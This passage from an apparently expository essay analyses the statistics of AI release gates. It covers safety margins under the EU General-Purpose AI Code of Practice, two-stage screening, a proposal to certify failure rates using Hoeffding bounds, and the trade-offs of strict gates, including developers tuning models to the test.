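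If the errors are normal and nothing else is known about the system, we can be 95 percent sure that the true risk is below 0.25 only if the standard deviation of the error is at most (0.25 − 0.18) / 1.645 = 0.043. Suppose the score is the failure rate in independent trials. A system whose true rate is exactly 0.25 would have 9 or fewer failures in 50 trials about 16 percent of the time, so 9 in 50 isn't very convincing. It would have 36 or fewer in 200 only about 1 percent of the time.

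Even a standard deviation of 0.043 may not be low enough if similar systems tend to be riskier. If their true risks average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, this system's expected risk is 0.23, and its true risk has a 27 percent chance of exceeding the limit.

### Safety margins in the European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires a safety margin. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules in August 2026.

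Measure 4.1 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to apply their criteria for acceptable risk "incorporating a safety margin", which must "be appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to allow for changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk (for example, a model may become more capable after the assessment), in the assessment itself, and in the safeguards, which someone might get around. Developers may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and they must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office.

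Measure 4.1 sets no minimum size or formula for the margin, so a developer could comply on paper with a very small one. But the uncertainties it lists include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which a developer can check by comparing the scores of models that passed earlier gates with what people later found those models could do. This comparison is a practical way to measure the winner's curse.

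For example, suppose the limit on a dangerous task is a 5 percent success rate, and past tests found, on average, half the success rate that emerged later. The developer should then aim to show a measured rate below 2.5 percent. With no successes allowed, this takes 119 attempts instead of 59. Unlike an ordinary guard band, this margin also allows for systematic error, as long as tests underestimate the new model's abilities no more than they did the old models'.

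### Screening first and confirming later

A two-stage gate gives every candidate an inexpensive test and retests only some of them. The earlier example, which required a score above 80 on two separate tests, was such a gate. It accepted about 50 of 1,000 models, with an average true value of 78.5. Testing all 1,000 twice and accepting the 50 with the highest average scores would raise the average true value to 79.0. But the two-stage gate retests only 159 models, and that saving is usually worth the small loss in true value.

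The confirming test must use new questions, or the luck that helped a model pass the first test will help it again. Even then, the second scores of models that pass both tests are 7.6 points too high on average, because the second cutoff also selects for luck. The second test is less informative than the first because the models that reach it are more alike, and its reliability among them is only 0.29. To report an unbiased score, the developer needs a third test that is not used in the decision.

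The first cutoff should be fairly low, because a good model that fails the screen is not tested again. A cutoff of 70 would halve the number of second tests and reject only about 7 percent of the models that meet the standard.

The results that a two-stage gate rechecks determine which type of error it reduces. OIML describes a laboratory that screens samples from farm animals for a banned steroid. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, but the laboratory sends a sample for confirmation only if the measured concentration is at least 2.37. The higher cutoff protects farmers from false accusations, but a sample with a true concentration of 2.20 would escape the screen about 80 percent of the time, and the laboratory would not test it again. Anthropic's two-stage classifier for Claude Code also rechecks only what the first stage flags, so it has fewer false alarms but more misses. To catch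 dangerous models that the first stage missed, a release gate has to recheck the models that pass.

Under the European code, developers screen a model with lighter tests throughout its development, and a worrying result can lead to a full assessment sooner. Developers must still carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market, even if the lighter tests found nothing.

### Certifying a failure rate

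In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators certify AI systems by their failure rates. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it covers. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if that bound is no higher than the acceptable rate.

The bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which works for independent results between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. With n results and a permitted error probability of α,

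upper bound = measured failure rate + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

The added margin acts as a guard band that shrinks as the number of trials grows. It is much larger than necessary when failures are rare, because the inequality allows for the worst possible variation in the results. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is at most 5 percent takes 600 trials without a failure using the inequality, but only 59 using the exact calculation for pass-or-fail trials.

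Good systems can therefore fail to get a certificate. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and a system's true failure rate is 1 percent. With 600 trials, the Hoeffding bound requires zero failures, and the system has only a 0.2 percent chance of achieving that. An exact test with the same 600 trials would allow about 20 failures, so the system would almost certainly pass. Doubling the trials to 1,200 would raise its chance of passing under the Hoeffding bound to about 94 percent, so the problem is manageable at this limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is very conservative and that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

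At very low limits, the number of trials required becomes impractical. The proposal's main example is a car's automatic braking system, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, borrowed from aviation. Even if each test image counts as one trial, a Hoeffding bound of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Testing a million images a second would take over 70,000 years. Levy and Perl describe how the certification would work but did not perform it on a real braking system.

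The bound also covers only part of the error. For each image, the method makes many slightly altered copies and estimates the chance of a mistake by fitting a bell curve to the system's confidence in wrong answers. In tests on small networks, these estimates came within one percentage point of the exact values, which is good for ordinary purposes but far too imprecise for a limit of one in a billion. When the bell curve doesn't fit, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the conditions until it does. A developer who does this after seeing the results is choosing a test that suits the system, and the certificate may no longer cover the conditions that matter.

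A system that fails can be retrained and retested, and each attempt is another chance of a false certificate. The regulator would need to limit the chance of a false certificate across all attempts, as some self-improvement systems do.

### The case against strict gates

Strict gates reject good models. In the example pool, a cutoff of 97.8 rejects about 97 percent of the models that meet the standard. Requiring a model to pass every test in a large suite has a similar effect. In Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, stricter rules didn't reliably produce better systems.

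Higher cutoffs also cause delay. A developer drawing models from this pool would have to train about 365 on average before one scored 97.8, compared with about six for a cutoff of 80. With half the noise and a cutoff of 84.4, it would take about 44. Meanwhile, people keep using the current model. If that model has a true value of 72 and a new one scores 85, the new one has an expected true value of 75.4 and is probably safer. Rejecting it because its expected true value is below 80 would probably leave users with the worse model. This argument is much weaker when the danger is a new capability, because keeping the old model then avoids the risk altogether.

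The most serious objection may be that strict gates encourage developers to tune models to the test. Suppose that training on similar questions adds 10 points to every model's score without changing its true value. This roughly triples the pass rate at a cutoff of 80, but raises it about 14-fold at a cutoff of 97.8, from 0.27 to 3.8 percent, so developers have much more to gain from tuning under the stricter gate. Tuning also lowers the average true value of the models that gate accepts from 81.1 to 77.8. They are still better than those the lenient gate accepts, but on average they no longer meet the standard.
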